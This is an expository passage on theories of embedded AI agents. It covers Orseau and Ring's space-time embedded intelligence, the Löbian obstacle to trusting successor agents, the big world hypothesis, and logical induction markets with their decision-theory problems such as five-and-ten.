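The first sum averages over what the policy might output and the second over what the environment might return. The distribution ρ (rho) describes the environment, *u* is the utility function, and γ<sub>t</sub> is the weight on step *t*.

This formula has a "max" only at the start, when the designer picks the initial policy with the highest value. After that, the agent's code determines its actions, within the limits. AIXI's formula also has a "max" at future steps.

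Orseau and Ring note that the definition is uncomputable, but the agent that satisfies it is computable. Finding the best program could take unlimited computing power, but the program itself runs on the limited machine.

### Moving the code into the world

The limited agent still has a private memory that nothing else can access. Orseau and Ring's space-embedded agent keeps its code and memory in the environment, which can read and change both. As in their 2011 delusion paper, the environment can replace the agent's proposed policy, and an infinitely fast outside device still runs the code.

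Once the environment has access to the agent's memory, separate channels for actions and observations become unnecessary. The agent can act by writing something in its memory for the environment to read, and the environment can deliver an observation by writing it there. Orseau and Ring therefore drop the symbols for actions and observations and keep only the policy that the agent proposes, π′<sub>t</sub>, and the one that the environment returns, π<sub>t+1</sub>:

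$$V(\pi_t,h)=\sum_{\pi'_t}\pi_t(\pi'_t)\sum_{\pi_{t+1}}\rho(\pi_{t+1}\mid h\pi_t\pi'_t)\,\bigl[\gamma_t\,u(h\pi_t\pi'_t\pi_{t+1})+V(\pi_{t+1},h\pi_t\pi'_t)\bigr]$$

Here *h* is the record of earlier policies and proposals. Such an agent can in principle predict that engineers will give it new sensors or more efficient code. Orseau and Ring say that AIXI cannot predict this, and that a Gödel machine can do so only if it has a special procedure for accepting code from outside.

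An environment that can read the agent's code can base rewards on that code. For any agent, there is an environment that always gives that agent a reward of 0 and every other agent a reward of 1. So no agent can be asymptotically as good as every other agent in all environments. The optimality theorem for Thompson sampling avoids this problem only because ordinary environments respond only to an agent's actions, not to its code.

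### Letting the world run the code

The space-embedded agent's outside device is unrealistic, because a real agent can't have more computing power than its world provides. In the last step, the environment runs the code too. Mathematically, this replaces π<sub>t</sub>(π′<sub>t</sub>), the probability that the agent proposes π′<sub>t</sub>, with the probability that the environment produces π′<sub>t</sub> by running the agent's code. Both sums now describe what the environment does, so Orseau and Ring merge them into one. The final definition is

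$$\pi^*:=\arg\max_{\pi_1\in\Pi^{\tilde l}}V(\pi_1)$$

$$V(\pi_{1:t-1}):=\sum_{\pi_t\in\Pi}\rho(\pi_t\mid\pi_{1:t-1})\,\bigl[\gamma_t\,u(\pi_{1:t})+V(\pi_{1:t})\bigr]$$

The symbols have these meanings:

- π<sub>1</sub> is the initial program, the bits that the designer puts into some block of memory.
- π<sub>t</sub> is the state of the agent at time *t*, and π<sub>1:t</sub> is the sequence of states up to then.
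- Π is the set of all possible states, and Π<sup>l̃</sup> contains those of at most *l̃* bits.
- ρ gives the probability that the world produces π<sub>t</sub> next, given the states so far.
- *u* assigns a utility from 0 to 1 to the sequence of states, and γ<sub>t</sub> is the weight on time *t*.
- *V* is the expected weighted utility from then on, and π* is the initial program for which it is highest.

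Leuenberger (2017), in *Applications of Algorithmic Probability to the Philosophy of Mind*, writes the same value without recursion, for the simpler case where utility depends only on the current state:

$$V=\mathbb E_\rho\Bigl[\sum_t\gamma_t\,u(\pi_t)\Bigr]$$

This is the average, over everything that might happen, of the weighted sum of utilities.

Actions and observations no longer have their own symbols. When a robot lifts its arm and sees a cup fall, both events are part of the world's change from one state to the next, which ρ covers. The time limit *t̃* is also gone, because the environment determines how much computing the agent gets done. If a program needs a million steps to work out how to dodge a rock that arrives after a thousand, ρ gives a low probability to states in which the program is still intact, so the program's value is low.

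The length limit *l̃* is still needed because nothing is known about the environment before the first step, and the best initial program might be infinitely long. It could, for example, contain a prepared response to every possible situation. In practice, *l̃* is the number of bits that the programmers are ready to use. It restricts only π<sub>1</sub>, and later states can be as large as the world allows. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (Hibbard, 2014) adds that a finite universe would make the limit unnecessary.

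This replaces AIXI's framework rather than repairing it, because the fixed interface between agent and environment is gone. The other two parts can largely remain. The designer still maximizes an expected value, although *u* need not be a reward signal, and ρ can be a universal mixture.

### A tape and a heart

In one of Orseau and Ring's two descriptions of such a world, the environment is a Turing machine with several tapes, one of which holds the agent. The machine uses this tape like the rest of its working memory, with no special interface or outside computer. Several agents can share the world in the same way.

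The other picture is a cellular automaton such as John Conway's Game of Life, an infinite grid of cells that are either on or off. Each cell's next state depends only on its present state and those of its eight neighbours. The initial program sets the starting state of a square of cells, so a designer with 10,000 bits can fill a square of 100 by 100. The cells around it may start in any state.

The square contains a pattern that Orseau and Ring call the agent's heart. The utility is 1 while the heart is intact and 0 otherwise. Gliders, small patterns that travel across the grid, may enter from outside and destroy the heart. The best initial square is the one whose heart is expected to survive the most steps. If *l̃* is large enough, this square may have to learn about its surroundings and react to them in sophisticated ways.

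Nothing in the square has to represent the utility function. The boundary between the agent and the rest of the grid may blur as soon as they interact, and the heart may drift away from its original cells. Orseau and Ring therefore suggest viewing the later states π<sub>t</sub> as a window onto whatever part of the world the utility function scores. The window can cover the whole grid, for instance if the designer wants as many live cells as possible.

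A small calculation shows how the definition ranks programs. Suppose that ten steps count equally, so each has a weight of 0.1, and the heart earns 1 for each step it survives. Program A leaves the heart exposed and survives each step with probability 0.9. Program B uses the first step to build a wall. It survives that step with probability only 0.8, but each later one with probability 0.99. Their values are

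$$V(A)=0.1\sum_{t=1}^{10}0.9^{t}\approx0.586,\qquad V(B)=0.1\sum_{t=1}^{10}0.8\times0.99^{\,t-1}\approx0.765$$

So the designer should choose B. If only the first three steps counted, A would be slightly better, with a value of about 0.813 compared with 0.792 for B. Neither program has to do this calculation or represent the fact that its heart can be destroyed.

### Ranking programs from outside

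An embedded agent that tries to predict the consequences of its actions seems to run into self-reference. Its calculation is part of the world it is predicting and changes that world, so a complete prediction would have to include the calculation. Orseau and Ring say their framework "circumvents this issue entirely". It assigns each initial program a value, given the constraints of the environment, and selects the best one. That program may or may not reason about itself, depending on which works better in its environment.

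The definition avoids self-reference because the ranking takes place outside the world. The designer who compares programs A and B is not on the grid, and the comparison uses none of the grid's steps. In this respect, the designer is now outside the environment, as AIXI used to be.

Orseau and Ring's definition identifies the program a designer should want, but not how that program reasons. AIXI's formula describes an agent that predicts with the mixture, plans ahead and takes the best action, even if nobody can carry out that method. Orseau and Ring's formula leaves open whether π* predicts or plans at all, so π* might be a sophisticated learner or something passive, like a thick wall.

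Orseau and Ring write that only the processes that define the initial program, such as its programmers, exercise "genuine choice". But they add that the programmers are also part of the environment, so the agent ultimately results from the initial conditions of the universe. They think their framework at least makes it possible to discuss how an agent came to exist, where it ends and its environment begins, and what it means for the agent to die. The traditional framework assumes that the agent exists from the first step.

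### When an agent has to trust its successor

A program that can rewrite itself has to choose its next version from inside the world. *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence* (Fallenstein and Soares, 2014) shows that this choice brings back self-reference. AIXI assumes that its future selves will maximize expected utility. An embedded agent sees its future versions as an ordinary part of the environment and needs some reason to expect them to behave well.

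The agent has a safe fallback policy, such as doing nothing, and a clever component called the suggester, which it doesn't fully trust. The suggester may propose another action if it also supplies a formal proof that the action has at least as much expected utility as the fallback. If the agent verifies the proof, it takes the proposed action. Otherwise it uses the fallback. As long as everything its formal theory proves is true, the agent does at least as well as the fallback policy. An action includes the agent's own next state, so even keeping the same code is a choice of successor.

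Suppose the suggester proposes creating a successor with the same design. The agent would like to argue that the successor will either use its own fallback or take an action it has proved to be at least as good, and that whatever the successor has proved is true. It would follow that the successor will do at least as well as its fallback, so creating it is safe if that fallback is no worse than the agent's current one. The same argument convinced the designers to build the first agent.

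The agent can't justify assuming that whatever its successor has proved is true. If both use the same theory *T*, justifying this would require *T* to contain the principle that everything *T* proves is true. Applied to the false statement 0 = 1, the principle implies that *T* never proves 0 = 1 and is therefore consistent. But by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, a theory of this sort that proves its own consistency is inconsistent, so it proves everything, including that a harmful rewrite is safe.

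The agent could instead use ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory, which mathematicians generally assume to be consistent. But ZFC doesn't contain the principle, so the argument fails and the agent can't approve even an obviously harmless rewrite. Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff had described this problem in 2013 as the Löbian obstacle, after a theorem by the logician Martin Löb.

Fallenstein and Soares use the procrastination paradox to show what can happen if an agent does trust its successor's proofs. The agent's goal is for somebody to press a certain button, no matter when. It can press the button now or do nothing and face the same choice at the next step with the same code. It reasons that if it waits, its later self will either press the button or have found an argument that the button will still get pressed eventually. It concludes that the button will get pressed either way,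 so it can wait. Every later version reasons the same way, and the button never gets pressed.

An agent that relies on ZFC can't complete this reasoning, so it falls back on pressing the button. The obstacle that prevents harmless rewrites therefore also prevents this mistake. A good solution would have to allow the rewrites without bringing back the paradox.

One partial solution uses a series of theories, each of which can prove that whatever the theory below it proves is true. An agent that starts with the seventh theory above ZFC can build a successor that uses the sixth, and so on. After seven rewrites it reaches ZFC and can't justify any more in this way. Fallenstein had earlier found a more promising series that goes upwards. Each theory in it can prove that the next one is right about any claim that a checkable statement, such as "up to time *t*, the AI does not destroy the world",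 holds for every *t*. An agent can use this series to justify any number of rewrites. Fallenstein and Soares sketch how to put comparisons of discounted utility into the required form if the utilities and discount weights are computable.

The Gödel machine also faces the Löbian obstacle, and it has a further problem with its fallback of carrying on as another Gödel machine. Because it can't prove that its own theory is consistent, it can't rule out that its unchanged self is inconsistent and could happen to find a "proof" in favour of the best possible policy. So it can't prove that any rewrite is strictly better than staying as it is.

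Fallenstein and Soares admit that real agents won't reason about the physical world by formal proof. They expect such agents to use logic when they want to be very confident about a successor's code, and they think similar problems will arise even when agents don't use logic. The procrastination paradox occurs in almost the same form in a system by Christiano and others that replaces proofs with probabilities. A logical inductor, however, does achieve a kind of trust in its later beliefs.

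None of this makes Orseau and Ring's definition inconsistent, since the best initial program may never prove anything about its successors. But their way of avoiding self-reference works only for an evaluator outside the world, not for an agent inside it that wants to apply the same standard to its own next version.

### Too few assumptions?

Wyeth and Hutter say that the framework seems to capture all the problems of embeddedness, but makes so few assumptions that they aren't convinced it is a useful theory of intelligence. AIXI's definition assumes a good deal about the agent and its hypotheses, which is why there are theorems about how fast its predictions improve or how a bad prior can mislead it. Orseau and Ring's formula applies to any block of bits in any world, so few conclusions hold for all the cases it covers.

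Another problem is that nobody knows ρ. Orseau and Ring write that "we greatly lack insight into ρ", where ρ stands for the universe we live in. The survival example was easy only because the probabilities were given. Hibbard considers the framework elegant and says its strength is that it can express any way of embedding an agent. But it makes no assumption about what the agent observes, so it includes no method for calculating ρ from observations. He concludes that it can't be the basis of a solution.

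Orseau and Ring suggest thinking of ρ as a universal semimeasure biased by everything people know about the world. Leuenberger uses this idea to study problems such as teleportation and mind uploading. He starts with the universal prior over sequences of states, each a complete description of a brain at one moment, and updates it on the agent's present state. Up to constant factors, the weight on another state then halves with each extra bit needed to describe it given the present one. This gives ρ a definite but uncomputable form, and Leuenberger says efficient approximations would require a new direction of research. The choice of universal machine could also affect which initial program comes out best.

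Hibbard proposes an agent that learns a model of itself. It records its past actions and the utility that followed them, and learns from this record to predict the value of its next action. The agent can't calculate what it would do with a faster computer without having one, but it can learn from experience how much more utility it tends to get when its resources grow. Hibbard compares this to chess programs, whose ratings rise with search depth regularly enough to predict how strong an improved program will be before anyone builds it. He argues that the self-model avoids circularity because an agent with limited resources learns only approximate models. His agent is more definite than Orseau and Ring's, but it brings back separate actions and observations. Its record also can't include its own destruction, so it would have to infer that danger from other evidence.

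Orseau answered some of these objections in his 2013 interview with MIRI. Some people worried that a theory about arbitrary blocks of bits loses the essence of an agent, which is to deal with inputs and outputs. He replied that the traditional framework also covers stones, which ignore their inputs and always output the same thing. He added that an artificial agent might copy itself across many computers and robots, making it hard to identify as a single thing with one input and one output. Others found the framework too difficult to use. He said that he and Ring had wanted something closer to the real world rather than something that makes theorems easy to prove, and he attributed any difficulty to the real world.

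This is a good defence of the framework as a description. It doesn't really answer Wyeth and Hutter, who accept that the framework describes embeddedness but doubt that it explains intelligence. Orseau also conceded that the traditional framework is often good enough. It can represent an anvil crushing a robot's body, as long as nothing can interfere with the robot's brain, such as by breaking, drugging or heating it. He thought this assumption would be especially unsafe for future artificial agents, because people will constantly try to tamper with their code.

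### An agent smaller than its world

One way to get more results from an embedded model is to assume more about the environment. *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis* (Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues, 2025) does this to study agents that never stop learning. The "big world hypothesis" is that the world is bigger than any agent in it. An agent may therefore lack the capacity to learn one final solution, so it should keep adapting what it has learned to its latest experience. Researchers usually model this by putting an artificial limit on the agent, but Lewandowski and colleagues wanted the limit to follow from the agent's place in the world.

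"Space-Time Embedded Intelligence" assumes that the environment can simulate any algorithm and that the same local rule governs every part of it, so what happens next at any point depends only on a finite neighbourhood. The Game of Life meets both conditions. An agent is a finite part of such a world, with some cells for input, some for output and the rest for its internal state.

An agent provably behaves like a standard reinforcement learner if its input cells are exactly the surroundings that can influence its internal state over a certain number of steps. It receives observations, updates its state and produces actions, and the rest of the world acts as its environment. So the interface that Orseau and Ring removed can come back as a feature of some regions of the world instead of a basic assumption. This partly answers the worry that embedded models lose inputs and outputs.

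Demski and Garrabrant listed being smaller than the environment as one characteristic of an embedded agent. Here it follows from the set-up, because the agent has finitely many internal states and the world has infinitely many. As a result, there are sequences of inputs and outputs that the agent can't produce. Making the agent larger helps, but it will always be smaller than the world. Lewandowski and colleagues say that Orseau and Ring's work did not consider how to learn with limited capacity.

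They also propose a goal for such agents, which they call interactivity. It is the length of the shortest program that outputs the agent's future inputs and outputs, minus the length of the shortest program that does so when given the agent's past. If an agent's next stretch of behaviour takes 100 bits to describe from scratch but only 40 bits given its past, its interactivity is 60. An agent that always does the same thing scores close to 0, because its behaviour takes hardly any bits to describe either way. An agent that flips coins also scores about 0, because its past doesn't help predict its future. To get a high score, an agent has to behave in complex ways that its past makes predictable.

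The shortest programs are uncomputable in general, so Lewandowski and colleagues use prediction errors instead. Their agent tries to increase the difference in error between a predictor that keeps learning and a copy that has stopped. They prove that an agent with this goal is limited by its capacity and that, if it stops learning, it does worse than it could.

The experiments use an especially simple case, in which the agent observes only its own actions. A deep neural network with ordinary nonlinear units failed to sustain its interactivity, and its actions had no predictable structure. A deep network with only linear units sustained its interactivity by producing a slowly changing wave. Adding layers to the linear network raised its interactivity a lot, while making the layers wider helped only a little.

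The theorem about learning applies only to interactivity, which measures the advantage of a predictor that keeps learning over one that has stopped. If the agent's predictor stops changing, the score is zero by definition. The theorem doesn't show that an embedded agent with another goal, such as keeping its heart intact, would also have to learn forever. A good wall might be enough to protect the heart in a quiet part of the grid. Lewandowski and colleagues call it a speculative thesis that interactivity is linked to a general ability to adapt, and they only conjecture that a highly interactive agent can learn other kinds of goal-directed behaviour.

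## What does logical induction put in place of a prior over worlds?

AIXI is never unsure of a logical fact, because it has unlimited time to calculate. Orseau and Ring's definition covers programs with limited time, but it doesn't describe how such a program should reason about calculations it can't finish. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) does describe this. Its reasoner assigns probabilities to mathematical sentences instead of using a prior over possible worlds. These probabilities are the prices in a market where small programs place bets.

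### Why a Bayesian can't wonder about a theorem

You can know what program a computer runs without knowing what it will output. The input might depend on a coin toss you didn't see, or the program might check whether the 87,653rd digit of π is even, which you haven't worked out. You can work out the digit just by thinking, but you have to look at the coin to learn how it landed.

Probability theory handles the first kind of uncertainty but not the second, which philosophers call logical uncertainty. One law of probability says that if *A* implies *B*, then *B* is at least as probable as *A*. Suppose the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. Every statement implies every mathematical truth, so "1 + 1 = 2" implies that the digit is a 7. A perfect Bayesian must therefore be as sure of the digit as of 1 + 1 = 2. The statistician I. J. Good recognized this problem in 1950.

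One could wait to apply the law until somebody has proved the implication, but a reasoner still wouldn't know what to believe before then. *Math for AI safety* (2026) raises the same problem for FairBot, a program that cooperates in a prisoner's dilemma if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate. FairBot either finds the proof within its budget or doesn't, and it can't use a probability that its opponent will cooperate.

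### Sentences as shares

Garrabrant and colleagues start with a deductive process, a program that publishes a growing list of sentences over a series of days. On day *n* it might publish every theorem of Peano arithmetic (the standard axioms for whole numbers) that has a proof of at most *n* characters. They compare the process to mathematicians submitting machine-checked proofs to a public database.

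A market is a program that sets a price between 0 and 1 for every sentence each day. A share in a sentence is worth $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false, so a price of 75 cents represents a probability of 75%.

A trader is a program that decides each day how many shares to buy or sell in various sentences. Its orders can depend on past and present prices. The trader must be efficiently computable, meaning its computing time on day *n* grows no faster than some fixed power of *n*. Its orders must also change continuously with the prices, so a tiny price change can't turn a large purchase into a large sale.

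The value of a trader's shares depends on which sentences are true, and nobody knows that yet. So the trader has a separate net worth in each plausible world, which is an assignment of "true" and "false" that agrees with the sentences published so far and with the basic rules for "and", "or" and "not". A trader exploits the market if its plausible net worth, over all days, never falls below some fixed limit but has no upper limit. The logical induction criterion requires that no efficiently computable trader exploits the market. A market that satisfies it is a logical inductor.

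A trader can profit from sentences that nobody ever proves. Suppose neither φ nor ψ is provable but "φ or ψ" is. A trader buys ten shares of φ at 20 cents and ten of ψ at 30 cents, for $5 in total. Once the deductive process publishes "φ or ψ", in every plausible world at least one of the two is true, so the shares are worth at least $10.

In a simpler market, a share would pay out only when somebody proved its sentence. *Betting on what is neither verifiable nor falsifiable* (2024) points out that prices would then estimate whether a sentence is provable. A sentence and its negation may both be unprovable, which would make both shares worthless. But in a plausible world exactly one of the two is true, so it makes sense for their prices to add up to one.

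The criterion weakens a standard argument for the laws of probability, which is that a bookmaker can set up a "Dutch book", a series of bets guaranteed to take money from anyone whose beliefs break these laws. But a bookmaker can do this just by knowing one logical fact that the other person doesn't, so only someone who knows all of mathematics is safe. Garrabrant and colleagues require only that no efficient trader can make unlimited gains, though a trader may still make a finite profit.

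### One trader at work

Suppose a program can quickly list theorems that are hard to prove, and the market prices each one at 40 cents when it first appears. A trader buys one share in a newly listed theorem and waits until the deductive process publishes that theorem. Until then, the share is worthless in some plausible worlds, so the trader could be down 40 cents. Afterwards, the share is worth $1 in all of them, and the trader has gained 60 cents. It then buys a share in another newly listed theorem. After a hundred rounds, the trader has gained $60 without ever risking more than 40 cents of its original money.

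This trader exploits the market, so a logical inductor can't keep such prices. A price of 0.99 wouldn't help, because a cent per theorem also adds up to an unlimited profit. The price of the *n*th theorem on day *n* must therefore approach 1. (The trader in this example switches abruptly between buying and not buying. The full proof uses a smoother version.)

Even if the *n*th theorem takes 10<sup>n</sup> days to prove, its price on day *n* must approach 1. Garrabrant and colleagues compare this to the mathematicians Srinivasa Ramanujan and G. H. Hardy. Ramanujan made brilliant claims, often without rigorous proof, and after checking enough of them Hardy could reasonably trust the next one. Similarly, suppose a slow program always outputs 0, 1 or 2, but nobody can prove this for all inputs at once. A logical inductor learns to expect one of these outputs for each new input long before anyone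 could finish running the program on it.

### Finding prices that no trader can beat

A program that satisfies the criterion has to withstand every efficient trader at once, so it isn't obvious that one exists. The case of one trader and one sentence is easy, because the market's price is computed from the trader's strategy. If the trader buys 0.7 − *p* shares at price *p*, the market sets the price at 0.7, and the trader buys nothing. If the trader buys at every price, the market sets the price at $1, and if it sells at every price, the market sets it at $0. The trader can't gain in either case.

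With several sentences, the order for each can depend on all the prices. We can adjust any list of prices by raising each one by the number of shares the trader would buy, or lowering it by the number it would sell, and then cutting off the results at 0 and 1. Because the orders are continuous, so is this adjustment, and Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees that it leaves at least one list unchanged. At those prices, the trader either leaves a sentence alone, buys it for $1 or sells it for nothing. Arbital's *Existence Proof of Logical Inductor* calls these the trader's "fair prices". A program can find them only approximately, so the trader may still make a little money. If its profit on day *n* is at most 1/2<sup>n</sup> dollars, its total profit never exceeds $1.

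The algorithm then lists all efficiently computable traders and combines them into one supertrader, which takes in more of them each day. The market sets fair prices for the supertrader, which limits its total profit. But one member could still make unlimited gains while another made unlimited losses. So each member gets a budget, and the supertrader cancels a member's orders before that member's losses can exceed its budget in any plausible world. Nobody knows in advance how much money a successful trader needs to risk, so the supertrader includes a copy of each trader for every whole-dollar budget, with weights small enough that their total possible loss is finite. If any copy could make unlimited gains, so would the supertrader, which is impossible because the market limits its profit.

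For example, suppose that when a sentence's price is *p*, one trader with weight 1/2 buys 0.8 − *p* shares of it and another with weight 1/4 buys 0.4 − *p*. At a price of 2/3, after weighting, the first buys 1/15 of a share and the second sells the same amount, so the market balances. If sentences like this one keep turning out true, the second trader eventually uses up its budget, and the price moves towards 0.8.

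This resembles Bayes's rule, which also shifts weight towards whatever has predicted well. But a logical inductor replaces the prior over worlds with a weighted collection of traders. The programs that AIXI weights must each account for every percept, whereas a trader can bet on one pattern it has found and ignore everything else.

### What follows from the criterion

The price of each sentence converges, because if it kept falling below 0.4 and rising above 0.6, a trader could buy low and sell high, making at least 20 cents each time. The limiting prices are coherent, meaning that they obey all the laws of probability. The prices of theorems converge to 1 and those of contradictions to 0, while the prices of undecidable sentences describe a probability distribution over all the ways of completing the axioms. So logical induction produces a distribution over worlds, but only in the limit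 of infinite time.

Before that, prices come to reflect logical relationships between sentences whose truth is still unknown. For the program that outputs 0, 1 or 2, the prices of the three possible outputs eventually sum to about 1. If exactly three sentences in each group of seven are true and nobody can tell which, the seven prices eventually sum to about 3.

Prices also reflect statistical patterns. If no efficient method predicts certain distant digits of π, the price of "this digit is a 7" approaches 0.1 and stays near it until the market has time to calculate the digit. The general guarantee needs conditions because sentences can be true or false together. Suppose a billion sentences in a row are all true if one unpredictable digit is even and all false if it is odd. The right price for each is 0.5, even though all of them may turn out true. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that average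 prices match the frequency of true sentences if that frequency converges, or if results arrive early enough to inform the next prediction.

The price of a sentence that the axioms neither prove nor refute never converges to 0 or 1. A trader with $1 could buy one share when the price drops below 50 cents, another below 25 cents, another below 12.5 cents, and so on, without ever spending more than $1. If the price fell to zero, the trader would own an unlimited number of shares that are each worth $1 in some plausible world. The limiting price of a sentence that the axioms don't refute is at least a constant times 2<sup>−κ</sup>, where κ is the length of the shortest program that prints the sentence. Simple sentences therefore have a higher lower bound on their price, much as simple environments get more weight in AIXI's prior.

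The limiting prices can also predict observations. To represent the bits that a sensor will record, one adds symbols to the language and leaves them unconstrained by the axioms. Garrabrant and colleagues show that the limiting prices then strictly dominate Solomonoff's universal semimeasure. Their total log-loss on any bit string is therefore at most a constant worse than the semimeasure's, but no constant bounds how much worse the semimeasure can do than the prices. However, no program can compute these limits exactly, and the theorem doesn't cover the prices on any particular day.

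### Trusting later beliefs

Suppose a sentence costs 50 cents today, but the market gives a probability near 1 that it will cost more than 80 cents in a year. A trader could buy now and sell later for a gain of more than 30 cents. If this kept happening, the trader would exploit the market, so today's prices must take account of the market's predictions of its later prices. Roughly, today's price for a sentence, conditional on its later price being above 80 cents, must be at least about 80 cents. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2017), in *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience*, call this strong trust in the inductor's own reasoning process.

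Fallenstein and Soares's agent couldn't approve a successor because Gödel's theorem prevented it from proving that its own theory is reliable. The theorem doesn't prevent an agent from assigning a high probability to that claim. A logical inductor learns from experience to expect that its axioms won't lead to a contradiction within any given number of steps. But this is trust in later beliefs, and an agent that builds a successor also has to trust what the successor will do.

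### A sentence about its own price

The sentence "today's price of this sentence is below 30 cents" is true if its price is 20 cents, so a buyer gains 80 cents. At 40 cents it is false, and a seller gains 40 cents. If traders could buy at every price below 30 cents and sell at every other price, no price would balance the market. But their orders must vary continuously with the price, so a trader that buys at 29 cents and sells at 31 must do neither at some price in between. Garrabrant and colleagues show that with a new sentence of this kind each day, the price tends to 30 cents.

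Each of these sentences is still definitely true or false. It is true if its price is 29.9999 cents and false if its price is 30.0001 cents, but the traders can't act on differences that small. If the proportion of true sentences converges, it must converge to 30%, because otherwise the prices would be biased.

A reflective oracle arrives at the same number for a liar machine with a threshold of 0.3, but it has to answer at random, while the logical inductor needs no randomness. Both results depend on fixed points, but the oracle may give any answer at the threshold, whereas logical induction doesn't allow traders' orders to jump there. The oracle must also meet its conditions exactly for every machine that consults it, so no program can compute one. A program can compute a logical inductor because it only has to withstand efficient traders in the long run.

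### How long it takes

Garrabrant and colleagues call their algorithm "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical". It uses its resources inefficiently and can't direct them to the questions that matter for a decision.

Much of this computation is unavoidable. If a logical inductor ran in polynomial time, an efficient trader could run it too and compute the exact price of the day's self-referential sentence in advance. The trader could then place a fixed order to buy or sell, which isn't a discontinuous response to the price, and gain at least 30 cents every time. A logical inductor must therefore take longer to run than any of the traders it has to withstand, just as AIXI is harder to compute than its hypotheses.

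No program can compute, for every sentence, how long its price takes to settle, either. Suppose one could compute a day from which any given sentence's price stays within 0.25 of its limit. A second program could then take the sentence "this program outputs 1" and compute its price on that day. If the price is above 0.5, the second program outputs 0, so the sentence is false and its price must fall to 0. Otherwise it outputs 1, so the sentence is true and its price must rise to 1. Either way, the price on that day was more than 0.25 from its limit, which contradicts the assumption.

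The theorems therefore guarantee little about any particular day. A logical inductor is still a logical inductor if every price is set to zero on day 23. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) notes that the theory gives no useful estimate of how much computation a reasoner needs for a given task, and no upper bound on what a reasoner with limited resources can do.

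One might want a reasoner to approach certainty about a universal claim, such as "every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes", as it checks more and more cases. Logical induction can't guarantee this, because no computable method can do so for all universal claims while being coherent in the limit.

### The five-and-ten problem

A logical inductor assigns probabilities to logical sentences but doesn't choose actions. One can build an agent from it by using those probabilities to estimate each action's expected utility and taking the action with the highest estimate. *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* (Garrabrant, 2017) shows that this method can fail even on a choice between $5 and $10.

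The agent compares the market's expected utilities for taking the five and taking the ten. Traders influence these expectations with conditional bets, which are cancelled if the condition turns out false. Suppose one trader starts with most of the money and bets that taking the five yields 5 and taking the ten yields 0. The agent takes the five, so the first bet is accurate and the second is cancelled. The trader loses nothing and can make the same bets the next day, so the agent takes the five forever.

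This market satisfies the logical induction criterion. Under this criterion, a trader can lose only on bets that somebody can settle, and nobody settles a bet about an action that the agent never takes. AIXI with a dogmatic prior gets stuck in much the same way, but its false belief is about an unknown world, whereas here the agent's own program specifies that taking the ten yields 10.

Agents that reason by proof can avoid the mistake in such a simple case. A commenter on Garrabrant's post writes that a logical inductor could avoid it too, if it gave probability 1 to everything already proved and kept its probabilities consistent with the basic rules of logic. But inductors are meant for decisions where the agent can't prove what its actions lead to.

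Another remedy is to make the agent take each action at random with some small probability ε. The false bet about the ten then loses money, and the agent learns to take the ten almost every time. One objection is that some actions are disastrous even if the agent takes them rarely. Garrabrant is more concerned that taking an action at random can have different effects from choosing it.

Suppose the agent also receives a bonus equal to $100 times the probability a predictor assigns to its taking the five. The predictor has the same beliefs as the agent and can't tell when it will explore. If the agent nearly always takes the five, it earns about $105. On the rare days when it explores the ten, the prediction is the same as usual, so it earns about $110. The agent therefore learns to prefer the ten, the predictor comes to expect this, and the agent's earnings fall to about $10 a day. In a prisoner's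 dilemma against an opponent that tries to imitate it, the agent learns to defect by the same process.

Garrabrant's second obstacle concerns knowledge that an agent would do better to ignore. An agent choosing between a five and a ten knows a bit that is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and a powerful predictor doesn't know it. When the bit is 1, the agent gets a large reward if the predictor expects that it would have taken the five on a 0. The best policy is therefore to take the five on a 0 and the ten on a 1. But an agent that sees a 0 takes the ten because it can no longer get the large reward, and seeing a 1 doesn't let it change what it would have done on a 0. So it always takes the ten and never gets the reward. Garrabrant says poker is full of such situations, because a player who wants to hide a strong hand has to consider that when playing weak ones.

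A Bayesian agent can solve this problem by going back to its prior and choosing a policy for both values of the bit, an approach called updateless decision theory. If the bit is the result of a calculation, the agent would have to go back to its beliefs from before the calculation. Garrabrant writes that a logical inductor has no such prior to go back to. So the lack of a prior over worlds allows a logical inductor to be unsure about mathematics, but it is also an obstacle to using the inductor for decisions.

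### Learning which advice to follow

*A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023) applies the market idea directly to choices. The agent faces a series of decisions, picks one option each time and receives a reward between 0 and 1. The theory never defines the reward an unchosen option would have given, so it doesn't need beliefs about untaken actions.

A choice between two options illustrates the trouble with such beliefs. The first always pays 1/2. The second pays 1 if the agent's program picks the first option and 0 otherwise. An agent that knew all logical facts would know its own choice and would prefer the other option, whichever it had picked, so no deterministic agent can both know all logical facts and choose optimally here.

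In their theory, a hypothesis is a program that recommends an option and promises a reward. The agent also states an estimate of its own reward. It is a boundedly rational inductive agent if it meets two conditions:

- Over time, its estimates are not higher on average than the rewards it actually gets.
- If a hypothesis keeps promising more than the agent's estimate, the agent must test it infinitely often by following its recommendation. It may keep rejecting the hypothesis only if the rewards in these tests fall short of the promises by a total that grows without limit.

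The self-referential choice is then easy. One hypothesis recommends the first option and promises a reward of 1/2. The agent always receives that reward when it follows the recommendation, so it can reject the hypothesis only finitely often. After the last rejection, the agent's estimate is always at least 1/2, and since it may not overestimate, its average reward must also be at least 1/2. To achieve this, it must take the first option nearly always.

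The five-and-ten problem works out the same way. Suppose taking the five gives a reward of 0.5 and taking the ten gives 1. An agent that always took the five would have to keep rejecting a hypothesis that recommends the ten and promises a reward of 0.9. The agent isn't allowed to do this without testing the hypothesis, and each test means taking the ten and receiving 1. It therefore can't keep avoiding the ten because of a false belief about it.

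The agent also learns to bet sensibly on mathematics. Suppose it repeatedly chooses between a fixed payment and a payment equal to some distant binary digit of π. If it can't predict these digits better than chance, it learns to take the digit when the fixed payment is below 1/2 and the fixed payment when it is above 1/2. The only way to follow Bayesian decision theory here is to calculate the digit.

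### An auction of promises

Oesterheld and colleagues show how to build such an agent with an auction. Each hypothesis has an account and bids the reward it promises, or its whole balance if that is lower. The agent follows the highest bidder's recommendation and uses the bid as its own estimate of the reward. The winner pays its bid and receives the actual reward, so a winner that bids 0.9 and receives 0.5 loses 0.4.

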